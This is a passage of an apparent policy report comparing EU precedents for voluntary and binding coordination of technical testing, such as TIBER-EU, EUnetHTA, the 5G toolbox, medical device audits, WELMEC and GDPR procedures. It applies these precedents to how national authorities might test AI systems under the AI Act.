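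2. The Authority issues the guidelines in 2014. They are not binding.
3. A Czech law tells the central bank to follow such guidelines when it supervises credit unions, unless it gives reasons for not doing so. The same law requires every credit union to have a management and control system.
4. A central bank decree requires credit unions to build the European guidelines into that system, unless a guideline conflicts with legislation.
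5. In September 2019 the central bank finds that the credit union NEY has not met the guidelines, treats this as a breach of the law, and orders it to check its capital regularly with a comprehensive stress test.

Hubkova lists four more decisions, from 2017 to 2021, with the same reasoning. Lawyers at the central bank and at companies it supervises also told her that the bank asks companies for documents proving compliance and may refuse a licence to an applicant that does not follow the guidelines.

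These decisions are direct evidence of practice, because a company had to change what it did. But Hubkova chose them to illustrate a mechanism and did not count the cases in which the central bank ignored a guideline. She thinks it is hard to see who could challenge the bank in court if it stopped enforcing one. The guidelines' force therefore depends on the supervisor's willingness to use them.

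An AI authority could use part of this method.

Example (the guideline is invented):

If the Commission recommended a measure of fairness for recruitment software, a national authority could ask every company it inspects for results on that measure. A company could still argue that another measure suits its product better, but it would have to produce those results first.

### How national competition fines came to resemble the Commission's

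The Czech case began with a guideline that the European Banking Authority addressed to national supervisors. In competition law, national authorities copied guidelines that the Commission had written only for itself.

National competition authorities enforce the EU's rules against cartels alongside the Commission, but a 2003 regulation left them free to decide how to calculate fines. In 2006 the Commission published guidelines on its own method. The method starts from the company's sales of the goods or services concerned, accounts for how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and adds an extra amount for the worst cartels. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's total turnover.

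Láncos compared the German and Hungarian rules with these guidelines. Germany's competition authority published a similar method in the same year. The Hungarian authority adopted the Commission's starting point (up to 30% of the sales concerned), the extra 15% to 25% of sales for the worst cartels, and the 10% limit. It uses this method even for purely domestic cases. By 2010, nine Member States, including Hungary, applied a 10% limit. Láncos also found similar rules in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom.

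Láncos interviewed officials in both authorities and at the Commission to find out why. They said the Commission had not encouraged anyone to follow its guidelines. The Hungarian officials gave practical reasons. They already applied the same law on cartels, the Commission's method had worked well, and writing another would duplicate the work. The Commission can also take over a national case, and a company's fine should not depend on who handles it. But another researcher, Katalin Cseres, sees strong pressure from the Commission on national competition rules, and Láncos leaves the question open.

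Similar wording did not always lead to the same fine, however. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the 10% limit must be the top of the scale of fines, while the Commission uses it as a cap on the final amount.

Example (all figures are invented):

Suppose 10% of a company's turnover is €10 million, and the authority calculates a fine of €12 million for a serious cartel and €20 million for a very serious one. If the 10% is a cap, the company pays €10 million in either case. If it is the top of a scale, only the worst cartels can be fined €10 million, so the fine for the serious one has to be lower.

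The German authority rewrote its guidelines in 2013 because of the ruling. A researcher who recorded only whether each country had a 10% limit would have missed the difference. Láncos compares rules, not the fines that companies paid, so her study shows agreement on a method but not whether the resulting fines were similar. In 2019 the EU made some basic elements of national fining rules compulsory.

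### Rejected and neglected guidance

Of the instruments in Hartlapp's study, only a 2013 Commission recommendation on investing in children had no effect. German officials knew about it and decided not to implement it. They found it very vague, and they disliked its shift in focus from families to children because German policy was closer to the earlier approach. No binding EU law on the subject accompanied the recommendation, so refusing to implement it had few consequences.

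Environmental guidance in Hungary seems to be more neglected. In a national database of court judgments going back to 2007, Láncos found only 13 references to EU soft law of any kind, 11 in competition cases and 2 in environmental cases. She also sent a questionnaire to the regional offices responsible for environmental protection. None completed it, and only one department replied, to say it was waiting for permission to answer.

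These offices' silence does not prove that they ignore EU guidance, and they have no public database of decisions where this could be checked. Still, the government had abolished the environment ministry in 2010 and divided its work among other ministries. The staff of the ombudsman for future generations, by contrast, told Láncos that they considered EU environmental guidance highly important.

Láncos also describes a general reluctance among Hungarian judges and officials to use sources outside national law. This reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, because the competition authority works in the same legal system and routinely uses EU guidance. The authority has a clear mandate and constant contact with the Commission, and companies cite the guidance in court.

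### Seven conditions for uptake

Regulators seem more likely to follow precise guidance, because officials can apply a definite instruction without much further work and others can see whether they have done so. The German law on equal pay took over a definition and a list of criteria, while the vague recommendation on children led to nothing. But the German government also disagreed with the recommendation on children, so it might have rejected a more precise version too.

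**Staff and money.** Officials need time to find guidance, understand it and change their routines. The weak use of environmental guidance in Hungary fits this argument, as does Hartlapp's finding that a lack of capacity held back the habitat rules in Germany. But Maggetti and Gilardi found no clear link between a securities regulator's staff numbers and its place in the network, and the comparison of four networks supports monitoring and interdependence more than resources as explanations. These studies measured adoption, and a few lawyers can put a guideline into a circular. Testing software requires engineers, data and computing power, so money probably matters more for AI testing than the adoption figures suggest.

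**Fit with national law.** A supervisor cannot follow guidance that its national law forbids, and in finance this is the usual reason supervisors refuse to comply. German officials who award public contracts were also wary of EU guidance that differed from the binding rules, because a losing bidder could go to court. Greece and Cyprus are counterexamples, but they had years to change their rules, whereas an official deciding a case has to apply the law as it stands.

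Regulators may be more willing to follow guidance they helped to write, because they know what it means and have already had their objections heard. German financial supervisors said guidelines were easier to accept because the arguments had taken place during drafting. In a 2007 survey by the securities committee, cited by Maggetti and Gilardi, 75% of national regulators rated the committee's influence on national regulation as quite high or very high. But less central regulators mostly caught up, and the Commission's method for fines spread even though it was not written for national use. Participation may therefore affect the speed of adoption more than its final extent.

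**Visible monitoring.** Regulators care about their reputation among peers, so a published list of what each has done should put pressure on those that are behind. Of the seven conditions, this one has the best statistical support, from the comparison of four networks, and the German interviews show how officials experience it. The alignment of competition fines shows that regulators can adopt guidance without a formal review. Monitoring also tends to improve whatever it records. If a review panel scores national rules, regulators have more reason to change those rules than to change their inspections.

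**Pressure from companies active across borders.** A company that sells in ten countries would rather prepare for one test than for ten, and can press regulators to agree on one. Countries adopted guidance earlier in interdependent fields, and Hungarian companies often cite EU competition guidance in court because the competition authority uses it consistently. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies isolates what companies did to bring about adoption. A company might also prefer a lenient national method to a strict common one.

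**A credible prospect of binding rules.** Regulators may follow guidance voluntarily if they expect a similar law later, because they then avoid changing their practice twice and may influence the law. Bach et al. (2016) distinguish such coordination "in the shadow of hierarchy" from coordination that is truly voluntary. The Commission may also rely on its own guidance to judge whether a Member State has applied EU law correctly, and then open infringement proceedings or demand money back (van Dam, 2020, *Guidance documents of the European Commission in the Dutch legal order*). It is plausible that these prospects lead regulators to follow guidance, but there is little direct evidence. The securities regulators caught up on compliance with guidance shortly before the EU replaced their committee with a stronger authority, but nobody has shown that they did so because they expected the change.

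### Which conditions AI testing meets

The table shows what each condition rests on and how far it is visible for AI in November 2026.

| Condition | Main kind of evidence | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Precise guidance | National laws and guides; interviews | Missing. EU guidelines mostly explain what the Act covers and contain no common test |
| Staff and money | Staff numbers; interviews | Unclear. Staffing is rarely public, and 16 Member States have not finished designating authorities |
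| Fit with national law | Rules adopted; reasons for refusals | Partly met. The Act applies directly everywhere, but some national laws are still drafts |
| Participation in drafting | Seats in working groups; interviews | Partly met. Each country has a seat in the AI Board's sub-groups, but these have not drafted a common test |
| Visible monitoring | Adoption scores; interviews | Missing. No public list shows which methods each authority uses |
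| Cross-border companies | Timing of adoption; court cases | Plausible. One country's decision can remove a product from all 27 markets |
| Prospect of binding rules | Mostly argument | Weak. The Commission has said it is not planning common specifications for now, and the Omnibus removed some of its other powers |

Precise guidance has to come first, because authorities cannot adopt a test until someone has written it. Monitoring would be the easiest to add next, since the Commission could ask authorities to state their methods in their annual reports.

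An authority asked whether it follows the recommended test for recruitment software could say yes even if it had only published the recommendation on its website. It would be more useful to ask how many recruitment systems the authority checked last year, how many of those it checked with the recommended test, and what it used for the rest.

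## What happened when other kinds of testing were coordinated voluntarily?

The EU has coordinated technical checks in four fields outside AI without a law that required it, and the results offer at least partial answers to such questions. Central banks agreed on how to stage cyberattacks on financial firms. Health agencies assessed new medicines together. Governments drew up common security measures for 5G networks, and the European Commission recommended how notified bodies should audit the makers of medical devices. Binding law followed in every field except 5G security, for which the Commission proposed it in January 2026.

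### Simulated attacks on banks: TIBER-EU

A bank that operates in six countries may have six authorities that want to know whether it could withstand a cyberattack. If each authority asks for its own test, the bank pays for six attacks on much the same computers. To avoid this, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed a common framework called TIBER-EU, which they published in May 2018. TIBER stands for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming", in which hired specialists attack a firm as a real attacker probably would.

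Drawing on the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*, a test runs roughly as follows:

1. A small control team inside the bank decides with the authority which critical functions to test, and hires two outside providers.
2. The first provider investigates who might attack this particular bank, and how.
3. The second provider, the red team, uses this information to attack the bank's live systems. The bank's own defenders do not know that a test is under way.
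4. Afterwards both sides report what they did, and the bank plans how to repair its weaknesses. An attestation confirms that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other countries can recognise it.

Banks do not pass or fail a TIBER-EU test, so the framework harmonises the procedure, including the roles, phases and documents, but leaves the content of each attack open. The ECB writes that the common requirements make results comparable, but this can only mean that the tests were of similar quality, because banks that faced different attacks have no common score.

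Countries also keep some freedom over the procedure. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), each country publishes its own version, which names the responsible authorities and the sectors covered. It can either invite firms to take a test or require them to. A Knowledge Centre at the ECB checks that the national versions are compatible with the framework and with one another, trains officials, and monitors how countries apply the framework. No body yet does this work for national AI tests.

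| Date | Countries that had adopted TIBER-EU | EU Member States among them |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 8 | 8 |
| December 2020 | 10 | 9 |
| September 2024 | 16 | Not stated |
| July 2026 | 20 | 17 |

The first figure comes from the ECB, the second from its *Fourth meeting of Euro Cyber Resilience Board for pan-European Financial Infrastructures (ECRB)* (2020) and the third from its *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024). The last comes from the list in *What is TIBER-EU?*, which includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

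Half of the 20 countries, including France and Spain, joined after the Commission proposed a binding law in September 2020, so the growth is not clear evidence that voluntary coordination worked. In 2024 the ECB linked some countries' interest in the framework to the coming law. The figures cannot show how many would have joined without it.

Ten Member States, including Greece, Hungary and Poland, were still not on the list in July 2026. *Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT)* (Mroczka and Piekutowski, 2026) describes such testing as a "new approach" for Polish financial firms, eight years after the ECB published the framework. Piekutowski works at the Polish financial supervisor.

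Adoption is also a poor measure of how much a country tests. The ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023) gives only a total for the whole EU, and the ECB repeated "more than 100" in September 2024, again without a breakdown by country. At the meeting in December 2020, two early adopters reported that many of their most important banks and market infrastructures had already taken part, so a few countries may account for a large share of the tests.

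Opinions differ on whether the framework solved the original problem of duplicate tests. The ECB wrote in 2024 that the common requirements guarantee mutual recognition. When the Commission proposed its law in 2020, it argued that Member States did not accept one another's results and that banks faced several sets of requirements for the same systems. Both may be right, because the ECB was describing countries that use TIBER-EU, while the Commission was describing the whole EU four years earlier, including countries with their own framework or none. A count of the tests that one authority accepted from another would resolve the question, but the ECB's paper does not include one.

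The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, later made tests of this kind mandatory for selected financial firms, normally every three years. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reports in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that the first cycle has begun and that more than 80 banking groups have received notice.

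The legislators required the technical standards for these tests to follow TIBER-EU, and the ECB considers the core requirements of the two identical. Some practices that authorities had developed voluntarily also became compulsory, including "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work through the attack together.

TIBER-EU remains voluntary. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence if the texts conflict, as the ECB (2025) explains in its guide for banks. The framework now serves mainly as guidance on how to meet a legal requirement. Malta, for example, covers both the framework and the DORA requirement in a single document, the MFSA's *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025).

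### Joint assessments of medicines: EUnetHTA

Before a health service pays for a new medicine, a national agency usually examines how well the drug works compared with existing treatments. This is the core of health technology assessment (HTA), which also covers devices and procedures. Agencies in many countries review the same clinical trials to answer much the same question.

The European Network for Health Technology Assessment (EUnetHTA) began in 2006 as a way to share this work. The EU paid part of the cost through one project and three "joint actions", the last of which ended in June 2021. Agencies developed common tools, such as a standard report structure, and wrote some assessments together, but they remained free to ignore the results. *Building a model of health technology assessment cooperation* (Garrett, Imaz-Iglesia and Willemsen, 2022) reports that the network grew from 35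 agencies in its first project to 81 in the third joint action.

The purpose was to replace duplicate national work, so membership is a poor measure of success. Garrett (2020), in *Implementation of Joint Assessments*, compared how agencies used the reports from the second and third joint actions. The medians below show how many times a report was used in national assessment procedures, counting only reports that had been available for more than six months.

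| | Second joint action | Third joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Countries using reports on medicines | 15 | 19 |
| Median uses per report on a medicine | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Countries using reports on other technologies | 13 | 17 |
| Median uses per report on another technology | 6.5 | 4 |

Use of the medicine reports more than doubled, while each report on other technologies had fewer users. Both kinds of report came from the same network under the same voluntary rules. Garrett attributes the rise for medicines to reports that arrived sooner and answered more relevant questions. For the other technologies, agencies did not always need a report on the topic, lacked staff to adapt it, or assessed the product at a different time from their neighbours. The third joint action had produced only seven reports on medicines by June 2020, so the figure of 14.5 is based on very few cases.

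These data come from the agencies' own answers to a survey. *Joint Clinical Assessments* instead looked for references to the joint reports in national ones. For six cancer medicines, an average of five national reports cited the joint assessment. For the other medicines, only 3 of 30 agencies did. The two results are compatible, since an official can use a report without citing it, but the measured level of use depends heavily on how use is defined. *Joint Clinical Assessments* also found no clear reduction in the time patients waited for reimbursement. The joint reports appeared on average 52 days after market authorisation for the cancer medicines and 33 days after it for the others, by which time some agencies may already have started work.

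The agencies never agreed on a single national method. In 2017 slides on the network's first two joint actions, Hanslik lists trust between agencies and common tools among the achievements, and low uptake and different national methodologies among the shortcomings. One difference is the comparator, the existing treatment that an agency judges the new one against. If doctors in two countries prescribe different drugs for the same disease, their agencies need different comparators. The joint reports dealt with this by including an average of four comparators.

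A joint AI test could do the same. If one authority wants to compare selection rates for all men and women, and another wants to compare them only for qualified men and women, a common report could include both comparisons.

Garrett and colleagues, who all worked in the network, also describe problems caused by its voluntary, temporary funding. Nobody could guarantee a team for every project, even one that members had made a priority. Staff left towards the end of each joint action because their contracts were running out. Working groups developed different procedures, sometimes for no clear reason. The participants concluded that a permanent scheme needs a secretariat, central support services and small project teams, with one agency leading and a second supporting it. They also wanted the scheme to allow more than one agency per country, which the AI Board's sub-group for market surveillance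 does not.

The Commission proposed a binding law in January 2018, when the third joint action still had more than three years to run. One recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)51*, states that national use of joint work "has remained low". The Commission needed that argument to justify its proposal, but *Joint Clinical Assessments* later reached a similar conclusion independently.

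Regulation (EU) 2021/2282 has applied since January 2025. According to Parltrack, a national agency must give a joint clinical assessment "due consideration", attach it to the agency's own report and state how the assessment was taken into account. The agency can still reach its own conclusion, so the arrangement is closer to "comply or explain" than to a common verdict.

Agencies had started 18 joint assessments by the end of June 2026. One was complete, 14 were in progress and three had been discontinued (Barbuto, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, 2026). By mid-July the Commission had published three reports (Beneluxa Initiative, *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports*, 2026). The Irish agency wrote the first report with support from its German counterpart, the same division of labour that Garrett and colleagues had recommended. *EU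 HTA in Practice* found that national preparations are advancing but remain uneven. The Commission's evaluation is due in January 2028 (European Commission, *HTA Regulation*, 2026).

### Security measures for 5G networks

In January 2020 the Member States, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency agreed on a "toolbox" of measures for 5G mobile networks. They worried that a supplier under the influence of a foreign government could spy on a network or disrupt it. An insecure network in one country could also harm its neighbours, but governments regard national security as their own responsibility. The toolbox therefore recommended measures and left it to each government to adopt them.

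Most of these measures concern legal powers and purchasing, so the toolbox is the least similar of the four schemes to AI testing. One measure, however, asks regulators to audit network operators and demand information from them. 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation* gives the results of the second progress report, from June 2023:

- 23 of the 27 Member States had strengthened their regulators' powers.
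- 18 had implemented the measure on audits, compared with seven in the first report, and eight more were working on it or planning to.
- 21 had passed laws that let authorities restrict high-risk suppliers, and three were preparing them.

An increase from seven countries to 18 in about three years is fast for a non-binding text. But the figures come from the governments themselves and don't show what the audits involved. One regulator might send engineers to examine an operator's equipment while another sends a questionnaire, and both countries would be counted among the 18.

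The gap between having a power and using it was larger for restrictions on suppliers. Of the 24 countries that had a law or were preparing one, only ten had imposed restrictions, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces next steps on cybersecurity of 5G networks*. The toolbox did more to align national laws than national decisions. A country that excludes a supplier may pay more for equipment and anger the supplier's home government, while strengthening a regulator's powers on paper carries neither risk.

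The European Commission said it was "strongly concerned" in its *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023), which also quotes the progress report's warning that dependency on high-risk suppliers could persist. On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would require mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their 5G networks (Cullen International, *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2*, 2026). They would have at most 36 months to do so (Inside Privacy, *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*).

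The law firm COBALT calls this a significant departure from the voluntary approach, while the European Parliament's summary of the proposal presents it as building on the toolbox. Both descriptions fit, because the draft would pursue the toolbox's aim through binding rules. The draft will bind operators only if Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they may change it first.

### Surprise audits of medical device makers

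The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its files. Its notified body visited the factory regularly but announced the visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. After the scandal, the Commission wanted notified bodies in every Member State to visit unannounced and test actual products.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* called for an unannounced audit at least every three years, and more often for high-risk devices, according to MedTech Intelligence. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day at the site, at the manufacturer's expense.

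The Recommendation was not binding, but manufacturers had little choice once their notified body adopted it. *Unannounced Audit*, a customer information page from BSI, a large British notified body, says that BSI "must implement" a programme of unannounced visits. The British authority that had designated BSI, and could withdraw the designation, expected notified bodies to begin in the first half of 2014. The pressure thus came from the authority's existing powers, and the authority based its requests on the Commission's text.

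Not every authority asked for compliance. BSI (2014) lists a frequent question from manufacturers about why they had to comply "given the fact that not all member states enforce the recommendation". This is only a customer's question, and it doesn't identify the lenient countries. But it suggests that manufacturers could turn to the most lenient authorities, the same risk as with notified bodies for biometric AI.

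The Recommendation also left open how auditors should test a device once they were in the factory. The notified bodies, which had to apply the Commission's voluntary text, responded within 13 months with a more technical voluntary text of their own. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Testing during unannounced Audits* (2014), issued that October, set out an interim consensus on the content and location of the tests and the frequency of the audits.

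The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory and requires notified bodies to test a sample of the devices during them. But it set the minimum at one audit every five years, while the voluntary 2013 Recommendation had set it at one every three, so for some manufacturers the binding rule was less strict. The EU's legal database still marks the Recommendation as "in force", so a researcher who counted such entries would mistake it for an active voluntary scheme.

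### Did the laws follow because the voluntary schemes left gaps?

These histories suggest a pattern in which a voluntary scheme develops methods and builds trust, some countries stay behind, and a law then obliges them to catch up. The claim about methods is well supported, since DORA adopted TIBER-EU's core requirements and the Medical Devices Regulation adopted surprise audits. The evidence for trust is weaker because it relies on the judgement of people close to the schemes. The ECB credits trust among officials in its Knowledge Centre with part of TIBER-EU's success, and Hanslik counts trust as an achievement of EUnetHTA.

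All four schemes left gaps, but the laggards differed. In TIBER-EU, they are countries that have not adopted the framework, so it is the only scheme that recruiting more members would have helped. Nearly everyone joined EUnetHTA, but many agencies made little use of the reports. Under the 5G toolbox, governments took the powers but hesitated to use them. There is no public count for the surprise audits, only signs that some authorities did not insist on them.

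The order of events does not always fit the pattern either.

| Scheme | Voluntary phase began | Commission proposed a law | Law applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUnetHTA | 2006 | January 2018 | January 2025 |
| Audit Recommendation | September 2013 | September 2012 | May 2021 |
| TIBER-EU | May 2018 | September 2020 | January 2025 |
| 5G toolbox | January 2020 | January 2026 | Not adopted when proposed; no date yet |

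The Commission issued the Recommendation on audits a year after it proposed the Medical Devices Regulation, as a stopgap while Parliament and the Council negotiated. The Recommendation's weaknesses therefore cannot have caused the law. DORA covers far more than simulated attacks, including incident reports and contracts with cloud providers, and the EU would probably have wanted such a law even if all 27 Member States had adopted TIBER-EU. Still, in three of the four fields the Commission criticised the results of voluntary coordination before or when it proposed a law. It pointed to the low use of joint health assessments, the continuing dependence on high-risk 5G suppliers, and the differences between national frameworks for simulated attacks, whose results other countries did not accept.

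The comparison has a more basic weakness, because it covers only four fields, and the EU later passed or proposed laws in all of them. Schemes that end in a law are easy to find because the law's recitals and evaluations describe them, while schemes that worked quietly or were forgotten leave fewer documents. The four cases can show how a voluntary scheme turns into law, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list all the schemes that began in a given period and follow each one. The list would include the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, most of whose role passed to newer funding programmes rather than to a law.

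A later binding law may not make practice uniform. The four cases do not show that a voluntary scheme must become compulsory to survive, and at least one has lasted more than 35 years.

### A voluntary scheme that lasted: WELMEC

WELMEC is a cooperation between the national authorities responsible for legal metrology, which covers the rules for scales, fuel pumps, electricity meters and other instruments whose accuracy affects what people pay. Authorities from 18 countries founded it in June 1990, and it now has more than 30 member organisations, according to WELMEC's *About Us*. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, has 31 members and eight associates.

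WELMEC's main products are guides on how to apply EU law on measuring instruments. Its *Guide on the General and Administrative Aspects of the Voluntary System* (2017) states that the guides are "purely advisory". They are still in use, and WELMEC revised the one on common applications of the two main directives in 2023. WELMEC's *Market Surveillance Guide (NAWID and MID)* (2025) covers the work of the authorities that check instruments on the market, and AI authorities lack a similar guide.

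WELMEC did not have to persuade countries to accept common requirements, because it was founded at the same time as the first modern EU directive on weighing instruments, which the same authorities had helped to prepare. Klenovský and Wouters (2024), in *The European single market for measuring instruments*, attribute the quality of measurement in the single market to uniform essential requirements and harmonised standards. Klenovský chairs WELMEC and Wouters is a former vice-chair, so they had good reason to credit its guides more.

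The legal requirements are also unusually precise. The directive on weighing instruments allows an ordinary shop scale with 5-gram divisions an error of at most 5 grams when it weighs 5 kilograms at its first verification. Inspectors in Lisbon and Helsinki apply the same limit and can test scales with weights that their national metrology institutes have compared, so the guide only has to cover the remaining details.

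EURAMET notes that the Commission recognises WELMEC's guides as reference documents. This gives manufacturers a reason to follow the guides without making them binding. None of this evidence shows how closely inspectors follow them. The cooperation may have lasted because it works well, or because the directives already settle most questions and disagreements over the rest are rarely serious enough to require a law.

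WELMEC is a more relevant precedent for AI than TIBER-EU in its early years. TIBER-EU, EUnetHTA and the 5G toolbox began without detailed binding rules on their subjects, whereas AI authorities, like the metrology authorities in WELMEC, have a binding law and need common methods to apply it. The important difference between AI and metrology is that the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, while the directive on scales gives a figure in grams.

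### What limits the comparison with AI

A guide on testing scales stays useful for a long time because the meaning of a kilogram does not change. AI test methods are much less stable. In the joint mathematics test of 2024, settings such as the limit on answer length were enough to change a model's score. If a guide fixed those settings, they might suit one year's models but cause tests to understate what the next generation can do.

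TIBER-EU offers a partial solution for AI evaluation, since attackers' techniques also change quickly. It sets out who does what, in which order and with which documents, and leaves the attack itself to specialists with current information. AI authorities could likewise agree that every test needs a frozen version of the product, a written record of the chosen measure, repeated runs and a report in a common format. Two authorities would then know exactly how their tests differed, but they could still reach opposite verdicts on the same product. TIBER-EU avoids this problem because its tests have no pass or fail.

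AI products also change faster than medicines. EUnetHTA's joint reports came a month or two after a medicine's authorisation, which was late for some agencies, but the medicine had not changed. A company can update recruitment software every week, so a joint report with the same delay could describe an old version.

Example (the company is invented):

If Finland's authority tests version 4.1 of a CV-ranking tool in March, the company may be selling version 4.3, which uses a different language model, by the time the Belgian authority reads the Finnish report in May. The Belgian authority could not rely on the Finnish result without knowing whether the update changed how the tool ranks women. The two authorities would need a rule on which updates require a new test, and a short set of test cases to run after updates that don't.

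EUnetHTA's participants reached a similar conclusion about medicines and asked for a procedure to update joint reports. The other schemes hold a simulated attack every three years or a surprise audit every three or five, and those intervals would be far too long for such software. The surprise audit itself might suit AI testing better than its timetable does. An official could buy the product as an ordinary customer and compare it with the version the company had submitted for testing.

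Another way to save work is to evaluate the parts of an instrument separately, as manufacturers can choose to do under the voluntary system described in WELMEC's 2017 guide. The part of a scale that senses weight can then be used in many different scales without a full new test each time. A general-purpose AI model is also a component of many products, and authorities would like to evaluate it only once, but its behaviour depends on the instructions and data that each product adds. A model that treats men and women alike in a general test may not do so when a company tells it to prefer job candidates without career gaps.

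The most serious difference between these cases and AI evaluation may be testers' access to data and systems. A medicine's manufacturer hands over its trial data because it wants health services to pay for the product, and a bank in a TIBER-EU test can give testers access to its systems. The maker of an AI recruitment tool may have neither that incentive nor that control. Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own products and do not need a favourable public report to sell them. Many also build on models from a handful of companies, which decide what outsiders can see and when to withdraw old versions. A national authority has legal powers over the provider, but it may have to go through the AI Office for information about the model.

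The 5G toolbox dealt with a similarly concentrated market, and governments were much more willing to pass laws than to act against a supplier. An authority could face the same dilemma if ten competing recruitment tools all used one model whose developer refused to cooperate, because restricting all ten would leave employers with few alternatives. Authorities would be in a stronger position if they agreed on the access they need and requested it together, because a developer can more easily refuse one small country than 27 countries making the same request.

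## Would binding rules make testing more uniform?

An EU law could require all 27 authorities to make that request, or to test recruitment software in the same way. The AI Act already sets binding requirements for products but leaves the authorities mostly free to choose their tests. A mandate could set how they test, how much they test, or whose decision prevails when they disagree. The EU has imposed such obligations in data protection and vehicle approval, with mixed results.

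### The case for a mandate

The argument has five steps:

1. If authorities test differently, companies can seek out a lenient one. For AI this applies mainly to notified bodies, and less to market surveillance, because an authority can check any product on sale in its country.
2. Different tests split the single market, because a company has to prepare for several of them. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, cites a survey by the European Investment Bank in which 62% of firms called the EU market fragmented for their main product. The answers also reflect differences in standards and consumer law, so they do not show how much testing contributes.
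3. People receive unequal protection. If an authority never tests recruitment software, job applicants in that country depend on a foreign authority to find the fault.
4. Voluntary guidance reaches willing and well-staffed authorities first. Ten Member States had still not adopted TIBER-EU eight years after its publication. On the other hand, most securities regulators that were slow to adopt the 2003 accounting standard caught up by 2010.
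5. Only an obligation will therefore close the gap.

The last step is the weakest because it depends on Member States complying with the law. Sixteen of them had not finished designating their AI authorities 15 months after a binding deadline. The obligation also has to address the cause of the differences in testing. For example, requiring a particular fairness measure does not help an authority that has nobody to run the software.

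Member States also enforce general product law unevenly, even though Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 binds every market surveillance authority. The authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023, but according to Ashton, the Commission still considers this insufficient and national performance uneven. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problems lie in enforcement and not in the rules.

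### The case for leaving methods open

Opponents of a mandate argue that evaluation science changes too fast for legislation. In *MARLA*, a paper on how regulators learn from applying the AI Act, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write that a company can revise its tests in days or weeks. National guidance may take months, and changes to harmonised standards or the Act take years. A test written into law in 2027 could be obsolete before legislators could amend it.

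This is a good reason to keep specific measures and limits out of the law, but a weaker objection to binding rules on procedure. Legislators could make steps like those of TIBER-EU compulsory and leave the measures to a document that experts can revise.

Opponents also argue that an authority without engineers might comply with a mandate only on paper, by copying the company's own figures into its report. The AI Act already requires authorities to have adequate staff and money, but that duty has not guaranteed either. A supporter could answer that a specific duty, such as 20 tests a year, would help an authority argue for a larger budget.

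Finally, using different tests may show which ones work. If all 27 authorities use the same poor test, none will get a result that makes the others doubt it. But variety only helps if authorities learn about each other's methods and results, a process researchers call regulatory learning.

### What regulatory learning requires

Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Office, divide regulatory learning into five stages: translating a legal requirement into a test, running the test, reporting the result, comparing it with other results, and adapting the test, the guidance or the law. They tried the scheme in two pilots.

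In the first test, the team checked a Luxembourg bank's customer service chatbot for bias. They began with seven customer characteristics, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven after talking to the bank's staff. The staff then sketched more than 100 test cases in English, French and German, which led to thousands of runs. The chatbot did not openly discriminate, but its safety filter refused some requests from one group and accepted similar requests from another, a difference the team had not designed its test to find.

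The second pilot tested an Italian start-up's AI agent, which helps companies write data protection assessments. The agent's performance differed significantly between English, Italian and French, so a test in one language would have been misleading. The start-up also had to pay the computing costs, which limited the amount of testing. If sandboxes generally require companies to pay these costs, their evidence will come disproportionately from companies that can afford long tests.

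Both pilots support the argument for variety, because a fixed list of seven categories or a test in a single language would have missed something. But Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show their scheme improved the outcome without a controlled comparison. The bank's finding also led to changes only at the bank. An authority in another country could examine a similar chatbot without hearing about the filter.

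The AI Act provides one route for such lessons. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the annual reports on regulatory sandboxes must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. Experience from finance suggests that this may not be enough. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms. They conclude that authorities need to set objectives in advance, keep negative results and report in comparable forms. Authorities could be required to report in this way and still be completely free to choose their methods.

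### Data protection: one law, different procedures

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds companies and authorities in every Member State. When a company processes personal data in several countries, the authority in the country where it has its main establishment leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, takes a binding decision.

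This central check can change results considerably. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but imposed €225 million after the Board's binding decision. A shared legal text had not prevented national authorities from reading it very differently, though one case does not show how often such differences occur.

The Board could settle a dispute over a draft, but it could not make the lead authority write one quickly. The law firm Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* describes criticism of delays and of inconsistent national procedures. The EU responded with a second law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which it published on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. The final text from the Council of the European Union sets these time limits for the standard procedure:

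| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after it confirms that it is competent |
| Other authorities comment | 4 weeks, or 6 if the lead authority extends the period |
| Lead authority responds to the comments | 4 weeks, or 6 in complex cases |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after it confirms that it is competent, or up to 27 in exceptional cases |

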